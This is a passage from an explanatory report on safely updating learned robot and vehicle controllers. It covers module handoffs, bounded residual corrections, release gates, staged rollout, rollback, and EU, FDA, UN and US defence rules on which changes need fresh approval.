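If one of the rotating policies inserts the peg at step 300, the clock still switches control at steps 310, 372 and 434, so three other policies act after the task is complete. If each had a 30% chance of leaving the peg in place, all three would do so only 2.7% of the time. Training did little to prepare them for this, because each had trained only from the standard starting position and on its own movements, never taking over from another policy.

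Qin and colleagues tested this explanation by changing one rule so that, once the peg was in, the policy in control kept control until the end. They used the final versions of the same policies, without further training. Under the original clock-based rule, the robot kept the peg in place in 4 of the 58 attempts in which it inserted the peg. Under the new rule, it did so in 32 of 56, and the fraction rose in all four training runs. Overall success rose from 3.3% to 26.7%.

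The contract had no end condition that depended on the state of the task. Reinforcement learning researchers have long included one in their definition of a reusable skill, which they call an option. An option consists of the states in which it may start, a policy, and a rule that uses the current state, rather than a clock, to decide whether to hand back control. Some methods also train each skill to finish in a state from which the next can start, which a time limit alone does not ensure.

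Even with the new rule, the robot lost the peg in 24 of 56 attempts, although no other policy interfered. So a contract should also require a module to maintain its result until another module is ready to take over. For the grasping skill, "parcel lifted" is a poor end condition if the parcel slips out half a second later.

The experiment shows that four modules can have compatible inputs and outputs, pass every check on data formats, and still undo one another's effects. It isn't evidence against modules in general, because it covered one simulated task and one learning method, and none of the four policies was trained for a particular part of the task.

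### Adding a bounded correction

A module can also work alongside the main controller instead of taking turns with it. The main controller π₀ stays frozen, and a small network *r* learns a correction to its commands:

*a* = π₀(*o*) + clip(*r*(*o*), −ε, ε)

The clip function keeps the correction between −ε and ε. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes this method, residual learning, as a way to repair a miscalibrated robot. Updates change only *r*, and whatever its weights become, every command stays within ε of the frozen controller's command for the same observation. An engineer can recover the original controller by setting the correction to zero.

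Limiting each command does not by itself limit where the hand ends up, because small corrections in the same direction add up from cycle to cycle unless the frozen controller removes the resulting error. The limit's usefulness therefore depends on how well the frozen controller corrects errors. Engineers can analyse this for a simple controller, but can usually only test it for a large learned one.

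NASA flight-tested an early version of this idea in 2006 on a modified F-15 fighter. A conventional controller flew the aircraft, and a neural network learned during flight to add corrections to help after damage. The researchers simulated damage by locking one side of the movable tail or changing how the canards, small extra wings near the engine inlets, responded to the aircraft's angle.

A tight fixed limit did not suit this purpose, because a damaged aircraft may need large corrections. But the network ran on a single computer with no backup, and a fault there could have sent a large, sustained command to the control surfaces. The first safeguard monitored the aircraft's motion and switched the network off if a value such as acceleration went too high. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulation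 in which this safeguard acted at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

The engineers therefore added a "floating limiter", which placed a window around the network's current command. Inside the window, the network could change its output at any speed. The window moved slowly to stay centred on the command, so a large correction could build up gradually. If the command reached the edge of the window, the limiter held it to the window's slow pace, stopped the network's learning and started a timer. If the command stayed at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch or 0.25 seconds in roll, the conventional controller took over alone. The same switch happened if the command left a fixed outer range. In the simulation, the floating limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g.

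The limiter was harder to set than a plain clip. Larson and colleagues used different settings for each axis, for each kind of simulated damage, and for the periods before, during and after the damage appeared. Real damage would not come with a label showing which settings to use.

The limiter also could not ensure that the corrections helped. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report mixed ratings from two pilots. With the canard fault, the network generally improved control slightly. With the locked tail, it reduced some unwanted coupling between pitch and roll, but the aircraft became much more prone to oscillate in pitch as the pilot tried to correct it. On one tracking task, a pilot's rating of this tendency worsened from 2 to 5. The limiter caused no unnecessary shutdowns in normal flying, but it disengaged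 the network a few times during aggressive manoeuvres.

Recent robot systems freeze much larger models. *Dejavu* (2025) calls continued fine-tuning of the large model after deployment "practically fragile" and instead learns a small correction to the model's proposed actions from the robot's own practice. The robot succeeded less often when a small network chose the whole action without using the large model's proposal.

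Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, fine-tuned the VLA π₀.₅ on 400 demonstrations of eight tabletop tasks, such as opening a drawer and hanging up a mug. They then froze it and let a small network learn on the real arm. The combined command was

*a* = clip(*a*_base + α·Δ*a*)

where *a*_base is the frozen model's command, Δ*a* is the small network's correction and α limits its size. The correction started at zero. A further set of networks estimated how well the task would go with and without the correction, and the arm used the correction only if the estimated benefit was large enough. Otherwise it followed the frozen model.

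Over five training runs, the average success rate in trials judged by people rose from 55% to 71.9%. The improvement was much smaller without the fallback to the frozen model. But the fallback depends on learned estimates, which can be wrong, so only the limit on the correction holds regardless of what the networks have learned.

One correction network served all eight tasks, so training it on one task could make it worse at another. Fang and colleagues gave more practice to tasks with low recent success but kept a minimum amount for the others, partly to detect regressions, which might not show in an average over all eight tasks.

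A tight bound (a small ε) keeps the robot close to tested behaviour, but it also prevents movements that the frozen controller would never make. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) taught robots new tasks from as little as one demonstration. The initial policy this produced sometimes succeeded in less than 5% of attempts. They found that the robots needed actions outside that policy's usual range, so their small network reads the frozen model's proposed action and outputs a complete replacement.

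*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course. Its small network also outputs complete actions, but training penalises it for departing from the frozen model's proposal. Success at a difficult screw insertion rose from 20% to 65%, and robots did the hardest part of some tasks up to three times faster. Like a penalty on weights, this penalty sets no hard limit. An auditor who sees "frozen base model" in a specification should therefore ask how far the added network can change the final command. Speed matters especially because if the hand itself moves three times as fast, it needs nine times the distance to stop.

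### Two kinds of sandbox

Engineers use "sandbox" for two protections. One is isolation, which restricts what a program can reach while it runs. The other is a test environment, such as a simulator or a fenced-off robot, where mistakes do little harm. Isolation continues after release, while a test environment protects people only until the new version leaves it.

Engineers on the F-15 project tested the network in simulators before flight, and in the air they ran it on separate processors that exchanged data with the flight computers through a defined interface. A sustained wrong command, the danger that most worried them, could still pass through that interface, so they also needed the floating limiter.

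On the warehouse arm, an isolated grasping skill might have these permissions:

- **Memory:** it can use only its own, so it can't alter the planner, the other skills or the speed cap.
- **Network:** it has no connection, so it can't download new weights or send camera images out of the building.
- **Files:** it can read its own weights and write to its own log.
- **Motors:** it can't address them directly, and every command passes through the speed cap.

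These restrictions are worth having, and they also limit the damage if an attacker gets control of the skill.

Suppose the arm carries a 5 kg box over a walkway, 1.2 m above someone's foot, and the skill opens the gripper. The skill has used only its own memory, contacted nobody and sent a valid command through the proper channel. The speed cap does not intervene because the hand is moving slowly. The box hits the foot at about 4.9 m/s, nearly ten times the hand's speed limit.

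A permission controls whether the skill may open the gripper, but safety depends on where the box is and who is underneath. Engineers could add a guard that allows the gripper to open only above the bin or the belt, but the box could also slip from a closed gripper. In the forgetting example, plastic-wrapped parcels needed 16 newtons, so a skill that applied 10 would drop them even though the contract allows anything from 5 to 20. Keeping the arm's path away from the walkway protects people from both kinds of drop, whichever version of the skill is running.

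A test environment could reveal the weak grip before release if it reproduces the slip. Zhou and colleagues point out that simulators only approximate contact. A simulator that overestimates the friction of plastic film would therefore show a secure grip. Testing a real arm in a fenced area gives better evidence, but it takes time and wears out or breaks equipment. Luo and colleagues note that engineers can restore a robot's software after a bad trial, but the damage to an object may remain.

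Practice on a real robot also shows which failures to expect. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, Fang and colleagues had to step in 30 times to rearrange the objects, 21 of them because the robot had dropped something in an awkward position. On their tabletop, a person could simply pick the object up.

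## Testing, staged release and rollback

A maker can gather most of its evidence about a new version before that version controls a machine. The usual order is to replay logged data, run simulations, run the new version beside the current one without acting on its outputs, and then give it to a few machines. Each step is closer to real work and riskier. Between steps the maker can set a release gate, a test that a candidate version must pass before it replaces the current one. The maker has to freeze the candidate, including its prompts, settings and guard, before testing it, because the results apply only to the version tested.

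### From logged data to the first machines

Replay feeds recorded sensor data to the new version and compares its commands with the old version's. It needs only computing time, and it finds crashes, slow responses and absurd commands. But the recorded images show the results of the old version's movements, so replay misses errors that build up from cycle to cycle. It would hardly distinguish the stable controller with *k* = 1.9 from the unstable one with *k* = 2.1.

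Logs support a stronger estimate if the old controller chose its actions partly at random. Suppose that in 1,000 logged attempts the old grasping skill tried 800 top grasps, of which 90% succeeded, and 200 side grasps, of which 95% succeeded. The new version would use top grasps 20% of the time and side grasps 80% of the time. Each top grasp in the log is therefore weighted by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each side grasp by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The 720 successful top grasps contribute 180 and the 190 successful side grasps contribute 760, so the new version's estimated success rate is 940 in 1,000, or 94%.

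*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses importance sampling to judge a new policy from logs of earlier ones, weighting each logged attempt by how likely the new policy is to produce it relative to the old one. This works poorly for fast control because the weights of successive decisions multiply. If an attempt takes 100 commands and the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to give each of them, that attempt gets a weight of almost 14,000, and a handful of attempts can decide the result. If the old policy never tried a movement that the new one prefers, the log contains no evidence about it, and the method tends to underestimate the new policy.

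In simulation, the new version's commands affect what it sees next. The old and new versions can also start from identical scenes, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose each version succeeds in 90% of 400 scenes. If they face different scenes, the standard error of the difference between them is 2.1 percentage points. If they face the same scenes and their outcomes differ in 4% of them, the standard error is 1 point. Matching that precision with different scenes would take about 1,800 scenes per version.

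In silent running, the new version receives live sensor data on a working machine and computes commands that never reach the motors, as in the first stage of a Simplex update. This tests it on current parcels, lighting and cameras, and shows whether it computes commands fast enough on the real computer. Engineers can log every difference between the two versions' commands and watch the largest ones on video. As in replay, the old version's actions determine the new version's sensor data, so the test doesn't reveal errors that would build up if the new version were in control. It also can't show whether the new version's grip would have held.

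In a staged rollout, the maker installs the new version on a few machines first and extends it to more only if those do well. Suppose a maker has 500 arms in service, each lifting 2,000 parcels a day, and an update adds a fault that drops one parcel in 10,000. Releasing the update to every arm would cause about 100 extra drops on the first day. Releasing it to five arms would cause about one a day, and after three days the maker would have a 95% chance of having seen at least one such drop. The maker would still have to recognise the fault, which is easy if the old version never dropped parcels that way and hard if it already dropped ten times as many for other reasons.

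The first stage takes much longer when faults are rare. Waymo, which installed its school-bus hotfix in stages, was getting about one citation per 1.2 million miles before the fix. If a fleet covers 2 million miles a week, a twentieth of it would need about 36 weeks for a 95% chance of encountering a fault that rare. A maker also learns little about robot arms with worn pads if it starts with its newest arms in its tidiest warehouse. It should compare the updated machines with others running the old version in the same week, since an unusual batch of parcels could make either version look bad.

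### How much a clean test proves

If each run of a version fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. So after *n* runs without a failure, a maker can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 such runs, the limit is 1%, so at 2,000 lifts a day the arm could still drop up to 20 parcels a day on average. A single failure in the 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

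The runs also have to be independent. If engineers test the controller on lifting the same ten parcels 30 times each, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the parcel, they have effectively done about ten trials instead of 300, and the limit is about 26%. The calculation also covers only the conditions tested, so it doesn't apply to parcels that the engineers left out.

Comparing two versions takes more data than testing one. A maker needs about 340 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 95% to 90%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A maker that does only 20 runs of each will usually find no significant difference, and may be tempted to treat that as permission to release.

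An update can pass a test because the test was too imprecise to detect a loss. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which a new model is 20 points worse than the current one, the maker tolerates a loss of 5 points, and the measurement has a standard error of 10 points. A gate that rejects the model only if there is statistically significant evidence of a loss beyond the tolerance releases it 56% of the time. A gate that requires statistically significant evidence that the loss is within the tolerance releases it less than 0.1% of the time. Under the first gate, a maker that tests less is more likely to pass a bad update.

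The difference grows when a maker checks many groups of cases separately, such as types of parcel. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated 32 groups with 512 examples each, and made the model perform slightly worse on one group than the tolerance allowed. The lenient gate released the harmful model in 99.7% of trials, because it corrected for making 32 comparisons and so required stronger evidence of harm in each. The strict gate released it in 2.6%. Such a small excess loss is hard for any gate to detect, but an average over all cases would also hide this kind of regression.

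Strict tests need many examples. With the simplest bound that Zhang, Wu and Qian use, showing that a new version has lost no more than 5 points takes about 2,400 examples in every group, even if it scores exactly the same as the old one. On real images of digits, their procedure kept the old model in every run because there were too few test data. For a robot, each example may be a physical attempt, after which someone has to reset the equipment.

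A test also becomes less reliable when a maker uses it repeatedly. In another of their simulations, 100 harmful candidates were tested on the same data. Without a correction for the number of candidates, the gate released one in 97.5% of trials, compared with 3.0% with the correction. An engineer who repairs a rejected version and retests it on the same parcels makes a milder form of this mistake, so the repaired version needs new test data. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, recommend keeping a final audit entirely outside the update process, so that its results never influence the versions it judges.

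### High-confidence policy improvement

The release test of Thomas and colleagues builds in this separation. The user chooses a minimum performance ρ₋ and an acceptable probability of error δ, for instance 5%. The algorithm uses a fifth of the logged runs to pick one candidate and sets the rest aside to test it. In the version based on the *t*-test, it releases the candidate only if

*X̄* − *t*·*s*/√*n* ≥ ρ₋

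where *X̄* is the candidate's estimated average score over *n* runs, *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *t* comes from a standard table. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays.

Suppose a candidate grasping skill scores 0.93 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and ρ₋ is 0.90. With 100 test runs, the left side is 0.897, so the candidate fails the gate. With 400 runs and the same average, it is 0.913, so the candidate passes.

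Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of computing the lower bound. One uses no approximations about how the scores vary, but needed 900 runs to approve an improvement in a standard simulation where a car must climb out of a valley. Limiting how far the candidate could depart from the initial policy cut this to 400. The third, a bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the data and could approve improvements after as few as 50 runs, though its guarantee is only approximate. All three wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, well below the 5% allowed. The experiments were a small grid, the simulated car and an advertising problem, so they are weak evidence about robot arms. The guarantee also assumes that conditions will stay as they were when the logs were recorded, which would be false if, for example, a warehouse switched from cardboard to plastic wrapping.

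Later work changed what the test compares. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) searches for the policy with the best guaranteed advantage over the existing one, given uncertainty about how the world responds. The existing policy is always an allowed answer, with an advantage of zero, so the result can't be worse as long as the uncertainty estimate covers the world's true behavior. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies the statistical test to a separate measure of safety, using runs of the previous policy. That suits robots better than a single score, in which faster work could make up for more collisions. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) adapts the test to driving, adopting a candidate only when the lower bound on its performance exceeds the estimated performance of the current policy. The adopted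 policy then becomes the baseline for the next candidate.

### Many updates in a row

If a release gate has a 5% chance of passing a worse version, and 20 worse versions are tested independently over a few years, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" (Thomas and colleagues, ICML 2015) originally stated that the chance of at least one bad release over *k* updates is at most 2δ, where δ is the error rate allowed for each update. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to *k*δ. For 20 updates at 5%, the corrected limit is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The 64% figure may not apply to their algorithm, because its successive tests share data and so are not independent.

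A maker can instead divide one allowance for error among all future updates. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) gives update number *k* a share proportional to 1/*k*². The shares add up to a finite total, so a single 5% allowance covers an unlimited series of updates, even if later versions depend on earlier results. The table applies this to the rule for clean runs.

| Update | Its share of the 5% allowance | Clean runs needed to show a failure rate below 1% |
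|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | about 350 |
| 10th | 0.03% | about 810 |
| 50th | 0.0012% | about 1,130 |

The 50th update needs only about three times as many clean runs as the first, which makes this one of the cheaper protections available.

A release gate that compares each update only with the previous version can let small losses add up, even if it never makes an error. Suppose the gate allows the success rate to fall by 1% relative to the previous version, and every update uses that full allowance. A robot arm that starts with a 95% success rate would fall to 95% × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 57%, after 50 updates.

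The maker should also compare each candidate with the original release. If the original succeeded 95% of the time and the maker sets the floor at 93%, the third such update fails the gate because it would bring success down to 92.2%. The comparison with the last version is still needed, because without it an arm that had improved to 98% could lose five points in one update and pass. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for software agents. If the risks of error at the separate steps add up to no more than a chosen total, the final system beats the original by at least the sum of the certified improvements.

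The original version's old test score isn't enough for this comparison, because parcels and grippers change. The maker has to keep the original and rerun it alongside the candidate. When the tests themselves change, Zhou and colleagues suggest either rerunning earlier versions on the new tests or comparing all versions on a fixed subset of tasks.

### Two gates put to the test

Qin and colleagues tested a release gate on their simulated peg-in-hole task. In each of four training runs, they replaced three of the 13 successive candidates with versions damaged by adding random noise to the weights. The gate ran the candidate and the current version for 30 fresh attempts each, and accepted the candidate if its average reward was no more than 10% below the current version's.

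The gate stopped all 12 damaged versions, but this was an easy test because the researchers had chosen the amount of noise so that the damage would be well above the threshold. The measured losses were 16% to 36%. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the candidates that the researchers had not deliberately damaged, with rates of 0%, 0%, 40% and 50% in the four runs. Some of these candidates may really have been worse, since ordinary training can also cause regressions, so 22.5% is an upper limit on the rate of wrong rejections in this experiment.

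In a separate set of runs, the system released every candidate and returned to the previous version if performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It detected 9 of the 12 damaged versions and never reacted to an undamaged one. The three it missed were all in one run, with losses of 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4% by the detector's own measure. Without a gate or a rollback rule, the damaged versions reduced reward by 14.5% on average, and the loss usually lasted for about one more round of training.

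Losses can add up under these thresholds. A gate that allows a 10% drop at each update could let an arm lose 41% of its performance in five updates. The detector can also miss a gradual decline, because it compares each result with the median of the previous three, which falls along with performance. If performance fell by 7% at every update, each new result would be about 13.5% below that median, too little to trigger a rollback, and after ten updates the robot would have lost more than half its performance.

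Zhang and colleagues tested a gate that works during normal service. Their system, Robo-COP, combines the planner and VLA from the earlier pot-and-lid experiment, and decides both when to retrain the VLA and whether to adopt the result. A candidate gets a trial of up to 25 attempts, and the planner can fall back on the old version whenever the candidate fails. To be adopted, it must meet three conditions:

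- overall task success is no more than 10 points below the recent rate;
- no skill that an earlier update improved has become more than 10 points less reliable, if the candidate used it at least five times;
- a language model that reviews the logs agrees that the candidate has learned the skills it was trained for.

The second condition matters because Robo-COP trains each candidate from the original model, so a new version can lose what an earlier update added.

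On ten simulated tasks, Robo-COP succeeded in 73.8% of the final tests. The same system succeeded in 65.8% when it retrained the VLA every 30 attempts and released every result untested, and in 64.8% when the VLA never changed. Robo-COP's pre-release check rejected 5 of 12 retrained candidates. On four tasks it rejected the first candidate, and on three of those the fixed retraining schedule did worse than the unchanged VLA, which suggests that the check stopped real regressions.

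The 8-point advantage over the fixed timetable can't all be due to the gate, because Robo-COP also chose when to train. Chance also played a part, since each method learned only once per task. On the four tasks where Robo-COP kept its original VLA, it still beat the system with the unchanged VLA by 5.5 points on average. The gate also let some doubtful versions through. On a task of taking bananas out of a bin, Robo-COP adopted a new version and scored 72% in the final tests, compared with 90% for the system with the unchanged VLA.

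A trial of 25 attempts is too short to enforce a 10-point margin reliably. If the old version succeeds 70% of the time and the new one only 50%, the new one still has a 21% chance of meeting the first condition. The other conditions may catch it, but they too depend on few attempts, or on a language model's judgement. The trial did limit how much testing lowered the success rate. On a real robot arm, success during the learning period was 44% when one candidate was tried and rejected, compared with 46% for the system that never updated.

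### What rollback restores

To roll a machine back to an earlier version, the maker has to keep everything that version needs, including its settings, guard, maps and memory. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, restoring the old weights did not restore each module's record of its best past score, so a module could keep comparing itself with a version that was no longer in use. Robo-COP's planner writes notes about what works, and during a trial it may note that the VLA can't grasp a certain block. After a rollback, that note describes the rejected version and would keep the planner from using the restored one. Zhang and colleagues therefore mark such notes as unverified so the planner can test them again.

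It is safer for a robot arm to put down its parcel before switching versions, because the new controller may never have started from a mid-lift position. A car or drone can't always stop, so its backup controller needs to take over during the switch.

Even a complete rollback may not restore the old performance. Qin and colleagues point out that how well the restored weights work depends on an environment that may have changed since they were trained. For example, an old grasping skill might have held plastic-wrapped parcels with 16 newtons. If the pads have since worn smooth, the new version may have learned to use 20 newtons. After a rollback the arm applies 16 newtons again, and parcels slip that did not slip when the old version passed its tests. A maker that reruns the old version in every release comparison will discover this before it needs to roll back. An old version may also contain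 a security hole that a later version fixed, which gives attackers a reason to force a rollback.

Rollback also can't repair the lasting damage that Luo and colleagues warned about. If a new version hits the edge of the bin and bends one of the gripper's fingers, the restored version has to work with a bent finger, which none of its tests included.

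## Which changes need fresh approval

Even with good test results, a maker still has to find out whether the old approval covers the new version. If every change needed fresh approval, a maker that retrained its grasping skill monthly would have to apply twelve times a year. If no change did, the regulator would have assessed only the version that left the factory. Most rules therefore distinguish substantial modifications, which require a new assessment, from pre-authorised changes, which a regulator has approved in advance, along with their limits and tests, so that the maker can release them without applying again.

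Regulators use different limits to decide which updates need fresh approval. Some limit the machine's purpose, so an arm approved for moving parcels can't start lifting patients without fresh approval. Others limit its measured performance, the space it moves in, or the procedure the maker uses to develop and test a change. An update can stay within one limit and break another. For example, an update that makes an arm drop twice as many parcels could break a performance limit without changing the arm's purpose or workspace.

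### Substantial modification under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components in some regulated products. Before sale, the provider (usually the maker) must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets those requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), such a change requires a new assessment, even if the machine stays with the same user.

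A change that the provider planned in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification, even if it is a complete retraining, but an unplanned change could be one even if it adjusts only a single threshold.

It is less clear whether an unplanned change needs a new assessment if it only might affect compliance. The definition covers changes that affect compliance, so a maker whose own tests show no loss of compliance could go ahead. The Act's Recital 128, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, covers any change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. On that wording, almost any unplanned retraining would need a new assessment, because a maker can't be sure that retraining left every requirement satisfied until it has run the tests.

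Under Article 43(4) of the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. This form of pre-authorisation would suit the method of Lee and colleagues, in which a robot arm learns to correct for its own movement errors. The maker can't list the weights the arm will have after six months, but can state which matrices may change, how strongly the penalty pulls them back and which tests the arm must keep passing. A certified weight region could be evidence that the changes stay within the description.

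Makers don't have to follow these rules yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. Instead of applying from August 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I. The lawmakers' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 43 wasn't postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the articles that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed.

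The transition rules also give makers a reason to leave their designs unchanged. A type of system already on sale when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the maker can keep selling new units. For example, the maker of a surgical robot would have to meet the full requirements if it significantly improved the design after August 2028, but not if it left a mediocre design alone.

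### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has worked out pre-authorised change in more detail. Under section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device, and changes consistent with that plan need no further application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's current guidance on such plans for devices that contain AI. It also applies to the device part of some products that combine a device with a drug, so it covers more than software that reads scans.

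In a webinar on the guidance, FDA officials described the three parts of a plan. Suppose an insulin pump has a learned controller that sets the dose from glucose sensor readings, and the maker expects to retrain the controller whenever a new sensor comes out.

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device must reach. For the pump, it would list retraining for new sensors, and might allow no more low-glucose episodes than the original version causes.
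- The modification protocol gives the methods for developing, testing and installing each listed change. The pump's protocol might require test data from 500 patients whose data played no part in training, and a release to 50 pumps first.
- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

The maker then checks whether the plan's description lists the update, and whether the update followed the protocol's methods and met its performance targets. If both are true, the maker installs the update and documents it. A controller retrained for pregnant patients fails the first check, and one that causes too many low-glucose episodes fails the second. In either case the ordinary rules apply, and they usually require a new submission because plans are only for changes that would otherwise need one.

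The FDA limits performance and procedure directly, and it limits purpose through the list of changes. It also guards against drift. A plan applies only to the version of the device with which the FDA authorised it, so a maker that significantly changes the device outside the plan must establish the plan again. When a maker seeks clearance by comparing its device with an older one, the comparison must use the older device as it was before any changes under a plan. Comparing each robot update with the original release similarly stops small permitted losses from adding up.

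The quality of the plan matters more than the quality of any single update, because the FDA reviews the plan once and doesn't review later versions before patients get them. If the protocol lets the maker retest a rejected controller on the same 500 patients until it passes, the maker can follow the plan exactly and still release a worse controller.

### Task and movement space for machines in Europe

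For warehouse arms in Europe, the main law will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* on machinery, which replaces a 2006 directive in January 2027. Its definition of substantial modification is narrower than the AI Act's. A physical or digital change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also make necessary either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

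The updated skill that raised the weight of an arm and its load from 30 to 40 kg increased a risk, because it made the guard's braking rate wrong. If the remedy is a light curtain that the safety controls have to read, the update looks like a substantial modification. But if the maker only corrects a number in the existing guard, it adds no protective device and could argue that the arm needs no new assessment, even though the danger was the same.

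The regulation has special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. The manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither learning nor an operator may change settings in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. The assessment must also cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve.

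A fixed guard can enforce a movement space whatever the weights are, which makes this limit practical for a controller that keeps learning while in use. A task is harder to enforce. An arm that throws parcels onto the belt instead of placing them stays within its space, and its maker could claim that it is still doing its defined task. The limit also sets no minimum for performance, so an arm could comply while dropping more parcels every week.

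According to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body has to assess safety components that have self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The requirement depends on what the learned part does. A grasping skill behind a conventional speed cap would probably not need this assessment, because the cap provides the protection. It would probably apply to a learned filter that trains together with the controller, like the one in *FAITH*. This gives makers a welcome incentive to keep their safety components simple.

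The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour" in technical terms, as Cristal Standards (2025) points out, and lawyers and AI practitioners disagree about what the phrase means. A maker could sell a learned filter with frozen weights without outside assessment if the phrase covers only machines that keep learning in use, but not if it covers any behaviour that came from training.

The Digital Omnibus took machinery out of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation thus becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

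A commentary on the change, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, concludes that lawmakers moved the protection rather than dropping it, which is mostly right. The Commission has to carry over the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but it does not have to carry over Article 43(4). The maker of a robot arm that learns will instead rely on the machinery definition, which exempts changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. Unlike the AI Act's exception, that definition doesn't itself require the plan to have been part of a conformity assessment.

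### Cars and aircraft

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, mainly sets procedures for updating vehicle software in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. The authority that approves vehicle types first audits the maker's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the maker must identify which vehicles it suits, which other systems depend on the updated one, and whether it affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the maker goes back to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. If it doesn't, the maker records why and sends the update.

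The check on dependent systems requires makers to look for dependencies like the one behind Waymo's school-bus recall, in which a new prediction method changed what an old feature did. Makers may still miss one. The car must also be able to restore its previous software, or reach a safe state, if an installation fails. This protects against an interrupted download but not against an update that installs correctly and makes the car drive worse.

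The United States doesn't apply the UN regulation. Manufacturers there certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, so no federal agency had to approve Waymo's August 2025 release. Regulators mostly act afterwards, through recalls or, as in California's freeway order, by changing a permit.

Aviation is stricter about learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that are trained beforehand and frozen by the time of approval, and leaves out systems that learn in operation. The paper is guidance and bans nothing, but an airline supplier whose autopilot learned in service would have no agreed way to show that it was safe. The F-15 whose network learned in flight was a research aircraft. Retraining an approved model on the ground changes the aircraft's design, so it needs approval like other design changes. The Digital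 Omnibus added only that the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account in more of its aviation rules.

### Weapons that change after testing

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, has the most explicit rules on retesting. It covers weapons that select targets by themselves and many that do so only in part. After a weapon's initial operational testing, any further change must be appropriately tested to confirm that critical safety features have not got worse. Testers also look for new operating states and run additional tests on each new or revised state. If the ways the weapon can move between states have changed, the whole system may need operational testing again. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, cites machine learning as one cause of such changes.

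The directive defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. This is easy to apply to a gun turret that can search, track or fire. But retraining might keep these three modes and alter how readily the turret goes from tracking to firing, and a tester who only listed the modes would miss this change. Read literally, the definition also covers the weights, so a weapon that learned in the field would enter a new state with every training step, producing more states than anyone could test. The general rule on retesting changes applies under either reading, but it leaves the amount of testing to the Pentagon's judgement.

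A weapon that originally needed review by senior officials also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. Officials review it once before formal development and again before it enters service. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, though the waiver clause doesn't mention the testing rules.

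The directive also requires officials to verify, before a weapon enters service, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon that met the retesting rules by being very hard to change would fail this requirement.

The rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The memorandum also requires measures to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Vendors would then need consent to send these systems a materially different controller, but the memorandum doesn't define how much change is material.

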